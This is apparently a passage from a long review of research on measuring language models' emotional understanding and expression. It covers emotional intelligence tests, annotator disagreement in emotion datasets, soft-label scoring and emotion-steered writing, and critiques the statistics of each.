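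The other half test what Sabour and colleagues call application, choosing the best thing to do or say. Four annotators divided points among the options, and the option with the highest average became the reference answer. The annotators agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.85, but some of the answers seem partly a matter of taste. When Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games, the reference answer is to joke back, and a model gets no credit for choosing to apologise and promise to improve. Joking back is good advice for most friendships, but some people would appreciate the apology.

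| Model or strategy | Understanding (English) | Application (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18% | 56% |
| Random choice | 3% | 24% |

Sabour and colleagues conclude that understanding is much harder for the models than application. They acknowledge that the scoring contributes to the gap, and for GPT-4 it could explain the whole gap. An understanding question counts as correct only if the model picks both the right emotion and the right cause. If mistakes on the two parts were independent, a model that got each part right 77% of the time would get both right about 60% of the time. The mistakes probably aren't independent, so GPT-4's accuracy on each part is between 60% and 77%.

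GPT-4 scored lowest, at 50%, on scenarios that depend on seeing a situation from someone else's perspective, like the one about Susan's mother. Telling it to reason step by step didn't improve its overall understanding score, which was 58% with this instruction and 60% without it.

Forty-eight people also answered part of the test. They did better than the models on average, although GPT-4 came close to them on the application task. The comparison is rough because each combination of language and task had only 12 people, who answered 30 questions each. The result points in the opposite direction from SECEU, on which GPT-4 beat most of the students.

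### Models take tests written for people

Models outscored people by the widest margin in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and ran each test ten times per model. They compared the models' scores with the average scores of the people in the tests' original validation studies.

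| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Questions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a character most likely feels, or its likely cause | 42 | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions a character feels | 20 | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | The most effective action for a character | 44 | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | The two thoughts the test-taker would have in a bad moment at work | 28 | 56% | 86% |
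| GECo Management | What the test-taker would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 20 | 45% | 75% |
| Average | | | 56% | 81% |

In a typical STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The correct answer is relief. Psychologists set the test's answers using appraisal theory.

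All six models beat the human average on all five tests. The size of the lead is less certain, because the human samples were mostly students, with some university staff and online workers. Later in the same study, 467 people recruited online took the original tests, with short versions of STEU and STEM. They averaged about 62% across the five tests, which would cut the models' lead from 25 points to 19. This correction is also approximate, because the short versions contain different selections of questions.

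In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote a new version of each test, including the correct answers, and people took both versions. Schlegel and colleagues found that the two sets were equally difficult overall, with average scores of 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. But scores on some individual tests differed widely, in both directions. People scored 69% on the original short STEM and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was too easy to be much use. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version. The new questions may have been harder, or some of ChatGPT's "correct" answers may have been wrong. We can't tell which from this study, because the answer key came from the model.

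People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on ChatGPT's version, with an average correlation of 0.46, which suggests the versions measure something similar. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 is useful for drafting questions, but that psychologists still have to test them on people.

### Does the score mean the same thing for a model?

Psychologists care about scores on these tests because they are related to other things about a person. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions came across as warmer and more competent in workplace conflicts. The same link may not hold for models. GPT-5 had the second-best average on FACET's fixed-answer questions in English, but came eighth of nine when judges compared the models' replies.

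The two GECo tests have a more specific problem because they ask what the test-taker would think or do, while the other three tests ask about a character. In one GECo Regulation question, a boss complains about neglected work just after the test-taker has finished an important project. The options include remembering the client's praise and deciding that the boss is always unfair. A person who would react the second way may say so, even if they know it is unhelpful. A model has no such habits to report, so it can pick the thoughts that sound healthiest.

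The human scores fit this explanation. On GECo Regulation, two of the four options are healthy, and picking one healthy and one unhealthy option earns half a point. Choosing two at random would score 50% on average, so people's 56% was only slightly better than chance. The models' lead over people was also largest on the two GECo tests, at 30 points each. On STEU and GEMOK-Blends, which test whether someone can identify an emotion, the lead was 18 points. The 18-point lead is probably a fairer estimate of how much better the models were at understanding emotions, at least in tidy written scenes.

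Emotional intelligence also seems less closely tied to other abilities in people than in models. Among people recruited online, scores on the original tests had an average correlation of only 0.24 with vocabulary test scores, partly because the emotion tests are short and noisy. But a person can also have a large vocabulary and understand emotions poorly, and the early models in the EQ-Bench comparison rarely had such uneven abilities.

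*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) concludes that researchers can't transfer human tests directly to models, and should instead define what they want to measure in a model and build a test for it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with funding from Inflection AI, argues that a test with one written scene per question covers a narrower skill than people use, because people read emotion from faces, voices and timing, and correct their mistakes as a conversation goes on.

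These objections seem right about what the scores can't show, but they don't make the results meaningless. A model that identifies Alfonso's relief has got something right, whatever the same answer would show about a person. In their paper, Schlegel and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that models can give answers "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions, and they note that real conversations are messier than test questions. In a blog post about the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, they go further and claim that solving and creating such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding". The results support the first claim better than the second.

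### Could the models have memorised the answers?

An online supplement to a 2008 article contains all of the STEU and STEM questions, so the models may well have seen them in training. If so, they could answer from memory without understanding the scenes.

Schlegel and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in their limitations section. The second part of their study comes closest to addressing it, because ChatGPT-4 had to produce something new. To check whether its scenarios were only reworded originals, they had 434 people rate the similarity of each new scenario to each original on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted a rating of 5 or more as a close match, and 88% of the 105 new scenarios had none. One exception, about a woman who feels lonely after her favourite co-worker transfers to another branch, resembled three original STEM scenarios about losing touch with colleagues.

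This is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 can do more than repeat the tests. But memorisation could still have contributed to the 81%, because a model that has memorised old questions may also be able to write decent new ones.

More reassuringly, the models' lead in the study was no smaller on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, than on STEU and STEM. However, copyright doesn't guarantee that a text stayed out of the training data, and the GECo lead may be inflated for the reason given above. The models also made many mistakes on the public tests. ChatGPT-4 got only 72% on STEU, so it hadn't memorised the whole answer key. Contamination probably raised some of the scores, but it would have to add about 18 points to explain the whole lead on STEU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that scores fell by much less than that, an average of 7 points, when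 researchers changed the wording of MMLU questions, although the drop was nearly 20 points in law and ethics.

The newer benchmarks have the same weakness, because their questions are also online. Paech accepts that EQ-Bench questions could leak into training data, but argues that any benchmark carries this risk, that leaks may be detectable afterwards, and that it would be difficult to raise a score without training on the questions themselves.

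A better defence is to write a second version of each question with the same meaning but different wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends this and advises against using published questions verbatim. If a model does much better on the original wording, it has probably memorized the answer. But the rewording must not change the task. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) turned STEM's questions about characters into personal requests for advice, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?" That makes the questions more realistic, but a change in score could then come from either the new task or the new wording.

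### Where the scores stand in 2026

The scores above for SECEU, EQ-Bench, EmoBench and the human tests come from models released between 2020 and the start of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones. Paech's EQ-Bench 3 and 4 instead use conversations graded by a judge model. Other researchers have written new questions to test newer models, as in FACET and CHIARO.

CHIARO probably provides the closest thing to a current score on this kind of test. Like STEU, it has brief scenes and five options and draws on appraisal theory, but its reference answers come from human annotators rather than from the theory. It is also much newer than STEU. Bommana and colleagues published it in September 2026, after the models they tested had come out. GPT-5.5 answered about 68% of CHIARO's questions correctly, while the older and weaker models in Schlegel and colleagues' study averaged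 78% on STEU. Another 2026 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, missed 59% of the cases of joy in CHIARO.

Memorisation could explain some of the difference between the two tests, but so could the design of CHIARO, because its options for each person are either all pleasant or all unpleasant. In STEU, by contrast, a model can rule out regret and sadness for Alfonso just from the fact that his supervisor's departure is good news.

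## When the human annotators disagree

A character in *Friends* says, "I was surprised to see a kangaroo in a World War epic." Three people watched the clip and labelled the line for MELD, one of the sitcom datasets. One chose surprise, one anger and one joy.

Poria and colleagues removed the 89 lines on which all three annotators differed but kept those on which only two agreed. A model that gives the third annotator's label on one of those lines is marked wrong, so some apparent model errors may be the kind of disagreement people ordinarily have with each other.

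### Four dialogue datasets, labelled again

In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four new annotators label 200 lines from each of four dialogue datasets, choosing one emotion per line from the dataset's own list. The researchers counted the original label as a fifth. At least four of the five labels matched on only 35% of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Lines expressing rarer emotions, such as fear and disgust, mostly had no more than three matching labels. The researchers chose the sample to include every emotion in each dataset, so it may contain more rare emotions, and more disagreement, than the full datasets.

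| Dataset | Average kappa in the new study | Kappa from the original annotation |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DailyDialog | 0.29 | |
| IEMOCAP | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the right-hand column, the MELD figure comes from Poria and colleagues, the EmoryNLP figure from Zahiri and Choi, and the IEMOCAP figure from *Style Amnesia* (2025), a paper on speech models. Three exact matches would be a remarkable coincidence, since the original studies used different annotators, different lines and a different version of kappa. Some of the figures presented as new may be the old ones. If so, the re-annotation adds less independent evidence than it seems to, but the low agreement isn't in doubt, because the original annotators found the task just as hard.

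EmoryNLP's annotators had particular trouble agreeing. When they first chose from 37 emotions, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.008), so Zahiri and Choi cut the list to seven. Even then, about a quarter of the lines had no clear winner among the four annotators' votes. For those lines, the reference answer is the label chosen by the annotator who most often matched the majority on other lines.

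Having only the text also makes agreement harder. Before MELD, five crowd workers labelled largely the same *Friends* dialogues from the transcripts alone, with a kappa of 0.34. MELD's annotators also had the video and reached 0.43, but part of that rise may be because they were graduate students who had been briefed with examples.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues also looked for features of the lines that people disagree about. Lines with only two or three matching labels tended to lack emotion words and to have an unclear purpose or several purposes. "Fine, go without me" fits this description. A simple program used such features to predict the level of agreement with 58% to 84% accuracy, depending on the dataset, but it was tested on only about 25 lines per dataset.

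### Does accepting any human answer excuse real errors?

Ben Khalifa and colleagues scored models in two ways. First, they gave four open models the full test sets of three datasets, zero-shot and with the preceding conversation, and marked the answers against the original labels. Then they ran eight models on the re-annotated lines and accepted as correct any emotion that at least one human annotator had chosen.

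| Dataset | Macro F1, original label only | Weighted F1, original label only | Accuracy, any human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.42–0.52 | 0.53–0.63 | 79–93% |
| DailyDialog | 0.32–0.41 | 0.63–0.77 | 81–97% |
| EmoryNLP | 0.27–0.35 | 0.32–0.39 | 74–93% |
| IEMOCAP | | | 70–88% |

(The macro F1 scores are averages of the published scores for the seven emotions. Some of the published averages are lower because they divide by eight or ten labels, which suggests that the models sometimes answered with emotions that weren't on the list.)

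Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude from the large jump that many apparent errors reflect real ambiguity, but a program with no understanding would also do well under the looser rule. In EmoryNLP, 30% of the original labels are neutral. If five annotators each independently chose neutral 30% of the time, at least one of them would choose it on 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the lines. Real annotators agree slightly more than chance, so their neutral labels cluster on the same lines, which lowers the figure to roughly 74%. If the new annotators used neutral as often as the old ones did, a program that always answered "neutral" would therefore get about 74%, which matches the score of Llama 8B, the weakest model.

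The models do seem to favor safe answers. On the lines where they agreed with one another, 76% to 86% of their shared answers were neutral or positive, depending on the dataset, and they still tended to miss fear and disgust.

Qwen-32B's results on MELD are another reason for caution. Under the strict rule, it didn't get a single joyful line right, although joy makes up 15% of the test. Its published average includes an eighth label, so this was probably a formatting fault, such as writing "happiness" where the list has "joy". Under the looser rule, it scored 91%. The researchers may have fixed the fault before the second test, or the looser rule may have hidden it.

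The looser rule excuses real errors. It also gets easier to satisfy with every annotator, since another person can add an acceptable answer but never remove one. A fairer test would hold out one annotator, check how often that person's label matches at least one of the others, and score the model against those same remaining annotators.

As an alternative to collecting more labels, Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose a plausibility judge, a language model that reads a line and its conversation and decides whether a given emotion is plausible. It judges one emotion at a time, so it can accept several for the same line. They tried six judge models and compared their decisions with whether any human had chosen the emotion. Kappa ranged from 0.32 on IEMOCAP to 0.67 on DailyDialog, which is well above chance but far too low to treat the judges as interchangeable with people.

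A judge like this is only useful if it rejects bad answers, so the most important number is how often it accepts an emotion that no human chose. The paper reports "false positive rates" of 14% to 32%, but in all 24 results the rate is exactly 100% minus the accuracy. It therefore seems to be the overall error rate, so we still don't know how often the judges accept bad answers.

### Comparing whole distributions

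Another approach assumes no correct answer and compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the annotators' answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) makes this comparison on 2,000 GoEmotions comments and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a collection in which people rated emotion on numerical scales. Four models each responded to every text 40 times, for a total of 640,000 responses.

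For GoEmotions, they measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *p* be the annotators' share for each emotion, *q* the model's share, and *m* the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The sums run over all the emotions, and an emotion with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no emotion in common.

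For the kangaroo line, the annotators' shares are 1/3 each for surprise, anger and joy. If the model answers "surprise" every time, its share for surprise is 1, and the averages are 2/3 for surprise and 1/6 for each of the others. The first sum is 1/3 × log₂(1/2) + 2 × 1/3 × log₂(2), which is 0.33. The second is log₂(3/2), which is 0.58. Half of their total is 0.46.

| Annotators' choices | Model's answer every time | Divergence |
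|---|---|---|
| All anger | Anger | 0 |
| Two anger, one sadness | Anger | 0.19 |
| All anger | Anger and annoyance | 0.31 |
| Surprise, anger, joy | Surprise | 0.46 |
| Surprise, anger, joy | Sadness | 1 |

The average divergence was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, these models diverged from the annotators about as much as, or more than, a model that always gives the same one of three answers when the annotators are split among all three.

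Overconfidence can't be the whole reason. A quarter of the comments in the sample had unanimous labels, and a confident model that agreed with the annotators would score 0 on those. The zero-shot models averaged between 0.31 and 0.56 on them, so they must often have named an emotion that no annotator chose.

In some cases the models may have named the right emotion and then added others. The prompt told them to select all the emotions that apply, but if the annotators unanimously chose anger, answering with both anger and annoyance gives a divergence of 0.31, as the table shows. The published rates for each emotion imply that Qwen gave about 1.1 labels per answer, GPT-5.4-mini 1.6, Claude 1.8 and Llama 2.0. Qwen, which gave the fewest, also had the lowest divergence. Some of the gap therefore comes from how many labels a model tends to give, which has little to do with how well it understands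 the comment. The extra labels were often negative, and GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama all chose disapproval far more often than people did.

RoBERTa, a small model trained on GoEmotions, scored 0.30. That is closer to the best possible score than it looks, because even an ideal model couldn't score 0. If a third of all people would read a comment as surprise, a third as anger and a third as joy, an ideal model would give exactly those shares. But among three randomly chosen annotators, two will often agree and sometimes all three will, so the ideal model's divergence would average 0.19.

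However, the comparison probably makes RoBERTa look better than it is. Inoshita and colleagues seem to have drawn their comments from the whole GoEmotions collection, so many of them would have been in RoBERTa's training data. They also conclude that closing the gap requires training on the dataset, not a larger model. Their results can't rule out that a larger model would close it, because all four zero-shot models were small or low-cost versions.

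### Which comments divide people?

A model could give the wrong shares and still be useful if its answers varied more on the comments that people disagree about. Researchers could then send those comments to human annotators. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1.58 for an even three-way split.

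Across the 2,000 comments, human and model entropy correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 for the zero-shot models, so a model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which comments the annotators disagreed on. Part of the problem is again that, with only a few annotators per comment, the measure of disagreement is noisy, which would limit even a perfect model. But RoBERTa reached 0.47, so the zero-shot models missed a good deal of predictable disagreement.

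The models matched people better on some emotions than on others. For gratitude, the share of people who chose the emotion correlated with the share of model answers that did at between 0.63 and 0.76, and for love at between 0.51 and 0.66. The correlation was at most 0.15 for approval and 0.18 for realization. Inoshita and colleagues argue that the models do well where the text contains obvious marker words, such as "thank" for gratitude. They gave each emotion a transparency score, which correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people on that emotion.

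The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that BERT did best on emotions with telltale words. But the transparency score averages two things: how similar the emotion's name is in meaning to the texts with that label, and how many of those texts contain a word that a standard dictionary links to the emotion. The second tests marker words more directly, but its correlation alone was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 28 labels. A model is also unlikely to match people's shares if those shares are mostly noise. The human raters agreed most about gratitude, so the easy emotions may be easy partly because the human data for them is better.

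The EmoBank results support the same conclusion. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only at 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and for how dominant or submissive a text feels. Qwen had the smallest average error despite having the weakest correlations on all three scales, because it kept its ratings near the middle. A test-taker could similarly do well on SECEU by giving every emotion the same number of points.

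### Asking one model ten times

Inoshita and colleagues got their spread of answers by asking the question ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choices. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at 1 it picks words in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated.

Raising the temperature brought the answers slightly closer to the human distributions. Claude's divergence fell from 0.62 at temperature 0 to 0.58 at temperature 1, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Qwen's fell the most, from 0.55 to 0.45.

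More randomness is unlikely to solve the problem. People read the kangaroo line differently because they notice different things, have different histories and use the word "anger" differently. Ten answers from one model all come from the same system, so they show how uncertain the model is about its own answer, not how much people would disagree. If a model is certain that "surprise" is the best single label, repeated sampling will produce only "surprise", even if the model would also predict that many people would choose "joy". Inoshita and colleagues accept this and say they use sampling to estimate the model's own distribution, not to simulate a group of people.

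Asking a model directly how annotators would split works better than inferring the split from repeated answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on five tasks, three of which asked whether a GoEmotions comment expressed a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The model either estimated what proportion of annotators would say yes or predicted the most likely human answer ten times. The direct estimate came closer to the true split in 98% of the comparisons on highly contested items, but repeated sampling was usually better at finding the majority answer.

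Models trained to reason at length on problems with one checkable answer did worse at this. On contested items, they beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. But asking ordinary models to think step by step helped, so reasoning itself isn't necessarily the problem.

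Ni and colleagues also tested models of up to 671 billion parameters, so their evidence on model size is better than Inoshita and colleagues'. Larger models usually predicted disagreement better, but their advantage was slight on contested items, and smaller models did better on negative emotions in the random sample. Small models trained on the annotators' individual answers beat all the prompted models on the GoEmotions tasks.

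Using several models isn't equivalent to using several people either. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models and three people each judged whether an emotion label suited a passage. The models were unanimous on 85% of the passages, but their majority verdict matched the human majority on only 58%. When all three models agreed, they matched the people on only 66% of those passages. The sample deliberately included ambiguous passages, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary text. Still, a researcher who took the models' unanimity as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

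### Three sources of disagreement

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, published in November, show that annotators can disagree because they use the labels differently, as well as because they read the text differently. They analysed individual annotators' answers from GoEmotions, the English part of BRIGHTER, and Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which three annotators labelled roughly sentence by sentence.

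**Overlapping categories.** When one of the Hemingway annotators chose anger, another was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. They probably saw much the same hostility in the passage but named it differently. When one annotator chose fear, another was more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but individual annotators tended not to choose both. They seem to have treated the two emotions as competing readings of an approaching danger.

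Annotators differ in how sure they need to be before adding a second or third label. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 GoEmotions raters with other people who had labelled the same comments. The most restrained rater gave 0.24 fewer labels per comment than the others, and the most generous gave 1.94 more (although the next most generous gave only 0.71 more). Raters also differed in which emotions they labelled together, even after adjusting for how many labels they gave overall. One might often choose both anger and annoyance but rarely choose both joy and excitement.

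**Abstention.** One of the Hemingway annotators labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages and left most of the others blank. If blanks count as "no emotion", the F1 between this annotator and the first annotator is 0.08. On the 184 passages alone, it is 0.39. The other two annotators also agreed with each other more on those passages, so the increase isn't due only to how blanks are counted. In GoEmotions, raters could mark a comment as very unclear. Some never did, while one marked nearly 13% of their comments this way.

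BRIGHTER also distinguishes whether an emotion is present from how strong it is. Annotators disagreed roughly twice as much about whether fear or anxiety was present as about whether anger was. But those who detected an emotion disagreed about its strength to a similar degree for all six emotions.

These are patterns in the labels, and Öhman and colleagues are careful not to call them causes. An annotator who picks anger and then disgust may have thought of disgust only because anger brought it to mind. But the patterns matter for scoring, because very different sets of answers can look identical once a researcher combines them. The table adapts an example from Öhman and colleagues.

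| Situation | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Combined shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feelings | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | Fear 2/3, anticipation 1/3 |
| Competing readings | Fear | Fear | Anticipation | Fear 2/3, anticipation 1/3 |
| Missing answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank | Fear 2/3, anticipation 1/3 if the blank counts as "no emotion"; otherwise fear 1, anticipation 1/2 |

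If a model answers "fear and anticipation", its answer fully matches one person's in the first case and nobody's in the second, but the combined shares are the same in both.

### Soft labels, partial credit and levels of agreement

The combined shares in the table are soft labels, while a hard label keeps only the agreed answer. With soft labels, a benchmark can reward a model for predicting that people will disagree. Their main weakness is that most datasets have too few annotators to estimate the shares well. If 20% of people would see sadness in a comment, there is a 51% chance that none of three annotators will choose it.

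Researchers can also train models on soft labels. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, trained versions of BERT on the Hemingway passages. Macro F1 was 0.62 with hard labels, which here included every emotion that any annotator had chosen, and 0.59 with soft labels. But with soft labels, the model's probabilities were closer to the share of annotators who chose each emotion. Each model did best on the kind of target it had trained on, as one would expect, and the result comes from a single run on one novel.

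Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, found less of a trade-off on GoEmotions. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model either for choosing the majority label or for reproducing the annotators' shares, with extra weight on contested comments. Both versions reached a macro F1 of 0.59, up from about 0.35 before training. The version trained to reproduce the shares came closer to them, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.47 against 0.54 for the other. The distance is normally the square root of the divergence, so these numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The extra weight didn't clearly help here, as the distance was slightly lower without it.

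An easier option is to leave the model alone and correct its output, which is known as calibration. If a model reports disapproval twice as often as people do, a researcher can use some human-labelled comments to work out how much to scale its answers down. Inoshita and colleagues' best method learned a separate correction for each emotion. It cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models but slightly increased Qwen's. Calibration fixes consistent errors, such as overusing disapproval, but it doesn't help the model identify which comments are ambiguous.

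Partial credit for near misses, such as annoyance instead of anger, suits categories that overlap, but it doesn't address blanks or annotators' thresholds. And if the credit for each pair of emotions is fixed in advance, a model that answers "annoyance" gets the same score whether all the annotators read the comment as angry or were split between anger and annoyance.

Reporting scores by level of agreement is the simplest of the remedies and probably the best place to start. If nearly all annotators agree about a line, a model that answers differently is most likely wrong, so strict marking is fair. If they are evenly split, strict marking is close to arbitrary, and comparing the model's answers with soft labels is more informative. The scores should also be broken down by emotion, because the lines that people agree on are mostly neutral.

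None of this is possible if a dataset contains only the final labels. GoEmotions and BRIGHTER include the individual annotators' answers, so researchers can rescore old results on these datasets without collecting new labels.

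## Asking a model to write with a given emotion

The tests described so far score a model's answers about the emotions in a text. Expression tests instead score what the model writes when given an emotion or an emotional situation.

A model's attempt to express an emotion can be convincing in at least three ways: the emotion can be recognisable, its intensity can suit the situation, and the wording can sound natural. Suppose a model has to write a message from a friend who is hurt about being left out of a night at the pub. "I am heartbroken and devastated that you're going without me" is recognisable as hurt but far too intense. "I feel somewhat hurt by your decision to attend without me" is closer to the right intensity, but few people text their friends like that. "Fine, go without me" sounds natural, but a program that detects emotions may well label it neutral. Most of the tests below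 measure whether an emotion is recognisable, with less attention to intensity and hardly any to naturalness.

### Twelve points on a circle

Ishikawa and Yoshino chose 12 emotional states, spaced 30° apart on Russell's circle, where 0° is pleasant and 90° is activated. They converted each state into a valence and an arousal between −1 and 1. They then prompted nine models to play a character in that state, giving them the two numbers and asking for answers of a few sentences. For each state, the models answered ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?" and "How do you feel about the unpredictability of the weather?", so each model wrote 120 answers.

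A separate classifier, a version of BERT trained on GoEmotions, labelled each answer. Ishikawa and Yoshino had matched every label except neutral with one or two of Russell's emotion words, which gave each of those labels an angle. The score is the cosine of the angle between the requested emotion and the detected one. It is 1 for an exact match, 0 for emotions at a right angle and −1 for opposite emotions.

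For example, a request for 120° means a valence of −0.5 and an arousal of 0.87, close to where Russell places "afraid". If the classifier detects an emotion at 150°, a little beyond "frustrated", the two are 30° apart and the score is cos 30°, or 0.87. If the answer instead sounds purely pleasant (0°), the score is cos 120°, or −0.5.

Some of the matches are rough. Disgust counts as Russell's "frustrated", and surprise as "aroused". GoEmotions has no label for being tired or bored. The nearest is remorse, which Ishikawa and Yoshino matched with "droopy", so a character who sounds perfectly sleepy can score well only if the classifier mislabels the sleepiness as remorse.

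The table shows each model's average score. The last column comes from a second version of the test, in which the emotion was given as a word such as "afraid" or "bored" instead of as numbers, and the model was told not to use that word.

| Model | Emotion given as numbers | Emotion given as a word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.56 |
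| Command R+ | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Ishikawa and Yoshino compare these scores with a baseline of 0.061, the average similarity among the emotion labels themselves. A better baseline for the number version is probably 0. If a model ignored the request and always wrote in the same mood, that mood would be close to some of the 12 points and opposite others, so the cosines would cancel out. All nine models beat both baselines, though GPT-3.5 turbo did so only narrowly. When asked to answer a question about the future of AI at 120°, it didn't properly express displeasure.

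When the prompt named the emotion instead of giving a pair of numbers, GPT-3.5 turbo did much better and Llama 3 8B went from second-worst to best. The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.17. The models that scored low with numbers could apparently express emotions but had trouble working out which emotion the numbers stood for. Some of the difference may also arise because the 12 words don't match the 12 pairs of numbers exactly. People usually ask chatbots for "angry" and not for "valence −0.5", so the word version is probably the more useful measure of expressivity.

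An average cosine also doesn't show what kind of errors a model makes. Ishikawa and Yoshino interpret 0.5 as a typical error of 60°, which is too large to reliably distinguish joy from excitement. But three perfect answers and one with the opposite emotion also average 0.5. A novelist could more easily work with a model that is always slightly off than with one that sometimes expresses delight when asked for grief.

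The test doesn't measure intensity, because all 12 points are the same distance from the centre and differ only in direction. Mild fear and terror would get the same score. It doesn't measure naturalness either. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes broke character and wrote that it was "just a language model", and this didn't lower its score.

### How the classifier's errors limit the score

The classifier is a weak part of this design. On GoEmotions comments, it picks the correct label out of 28 only 58.9% of the time. Some of its errors are near misses, so Ishikawa and Yoshino also tested it with their cosine measure. Across 3,821 emotional comments, the average cosine between its label and the human label was 0.680. The two labels were within 30° of each other for 70% of the comments, but more than 60° apart for 22%.

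A model that expressed exactly the requested emotion every time would score about 0.68 instead of 1, because the classifier would mislabel some of its answers.

The errors lower other models' scores too. If a text misses the requested emotion by an angle *a*, and the classifier misses the text's emotion by an angle *b*, the score is:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

If the classifier errs equally often in both directions, whatever the text, the last term averages to zero and the average score is the model's real score multiplied by 0.68. On that assumption, GPT-4's 0.54 corresponds to a real score of about 0.80, and GPT-3.5 turbo's 0.15 to about 0.22.

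This correction is rough, because a chat model's answers may be easier or harder to classify than Reddit comments. GPT-4 turbo averaged 0.82 on a question about nature and urban development, so 0.68 isn't a strict ceiling, although with only 12 answers, luck could have affected the average. Answers that are easy to classify also aren't necessarily well written. GoEmotions classifiers rely partly on telltale words, which the number version lets a model use freely, so "I'm scared" would probably score better than a subtle description of someone checking the lock for a third time.

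There is also no human score for comparison. Ishikawa and Yoshino say this would be hard to get because researchers can't easily control people's emotions. But the models were playing characters, so the natural comparison is with writers or actors doing the same, who can portray a frightened character without being afraid themselves.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun on newer ones. The most similar study, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used the same 12 directions but applied activation steering instead of asking the models for an emotion. While a model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers work out how these numbers typically differ between, say, angry and neutral text, and add that difference while the model is writing, without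 changing the prompt.

Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models as they answered factual questions and continued emotionally neutral stories. A separate program rated the valence and arousal of the texts from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering towards pleasant raised valence by 0.75 and steering towards unpleasant lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards activated raised arousal by 0.50, but steering towards calm lowered it by only 0.16.

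So the calm part of the circle is difficult here too. The models may be bad at writing calmly, or the rating program may be bad at detecting calm. In Sun and colleagues' results, steering arousal barely changed valence, but steering towards pleasant raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering arousal directly. These results only partly support their description of valence and arousal as separately controllable.

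### Continuing and answering real posts

Another design starts from an emotional text that a person wrote. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, collected about 23,000 posts and comments on climate change from Twitter and Reddit and gave them to Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the continuation task, they told the model to imagine being the author and continue writing. In the reply task, they gave it only the post, without instructions. A classifier then labelled each original and generated text as neutral or as one of Ekman's six emotions.

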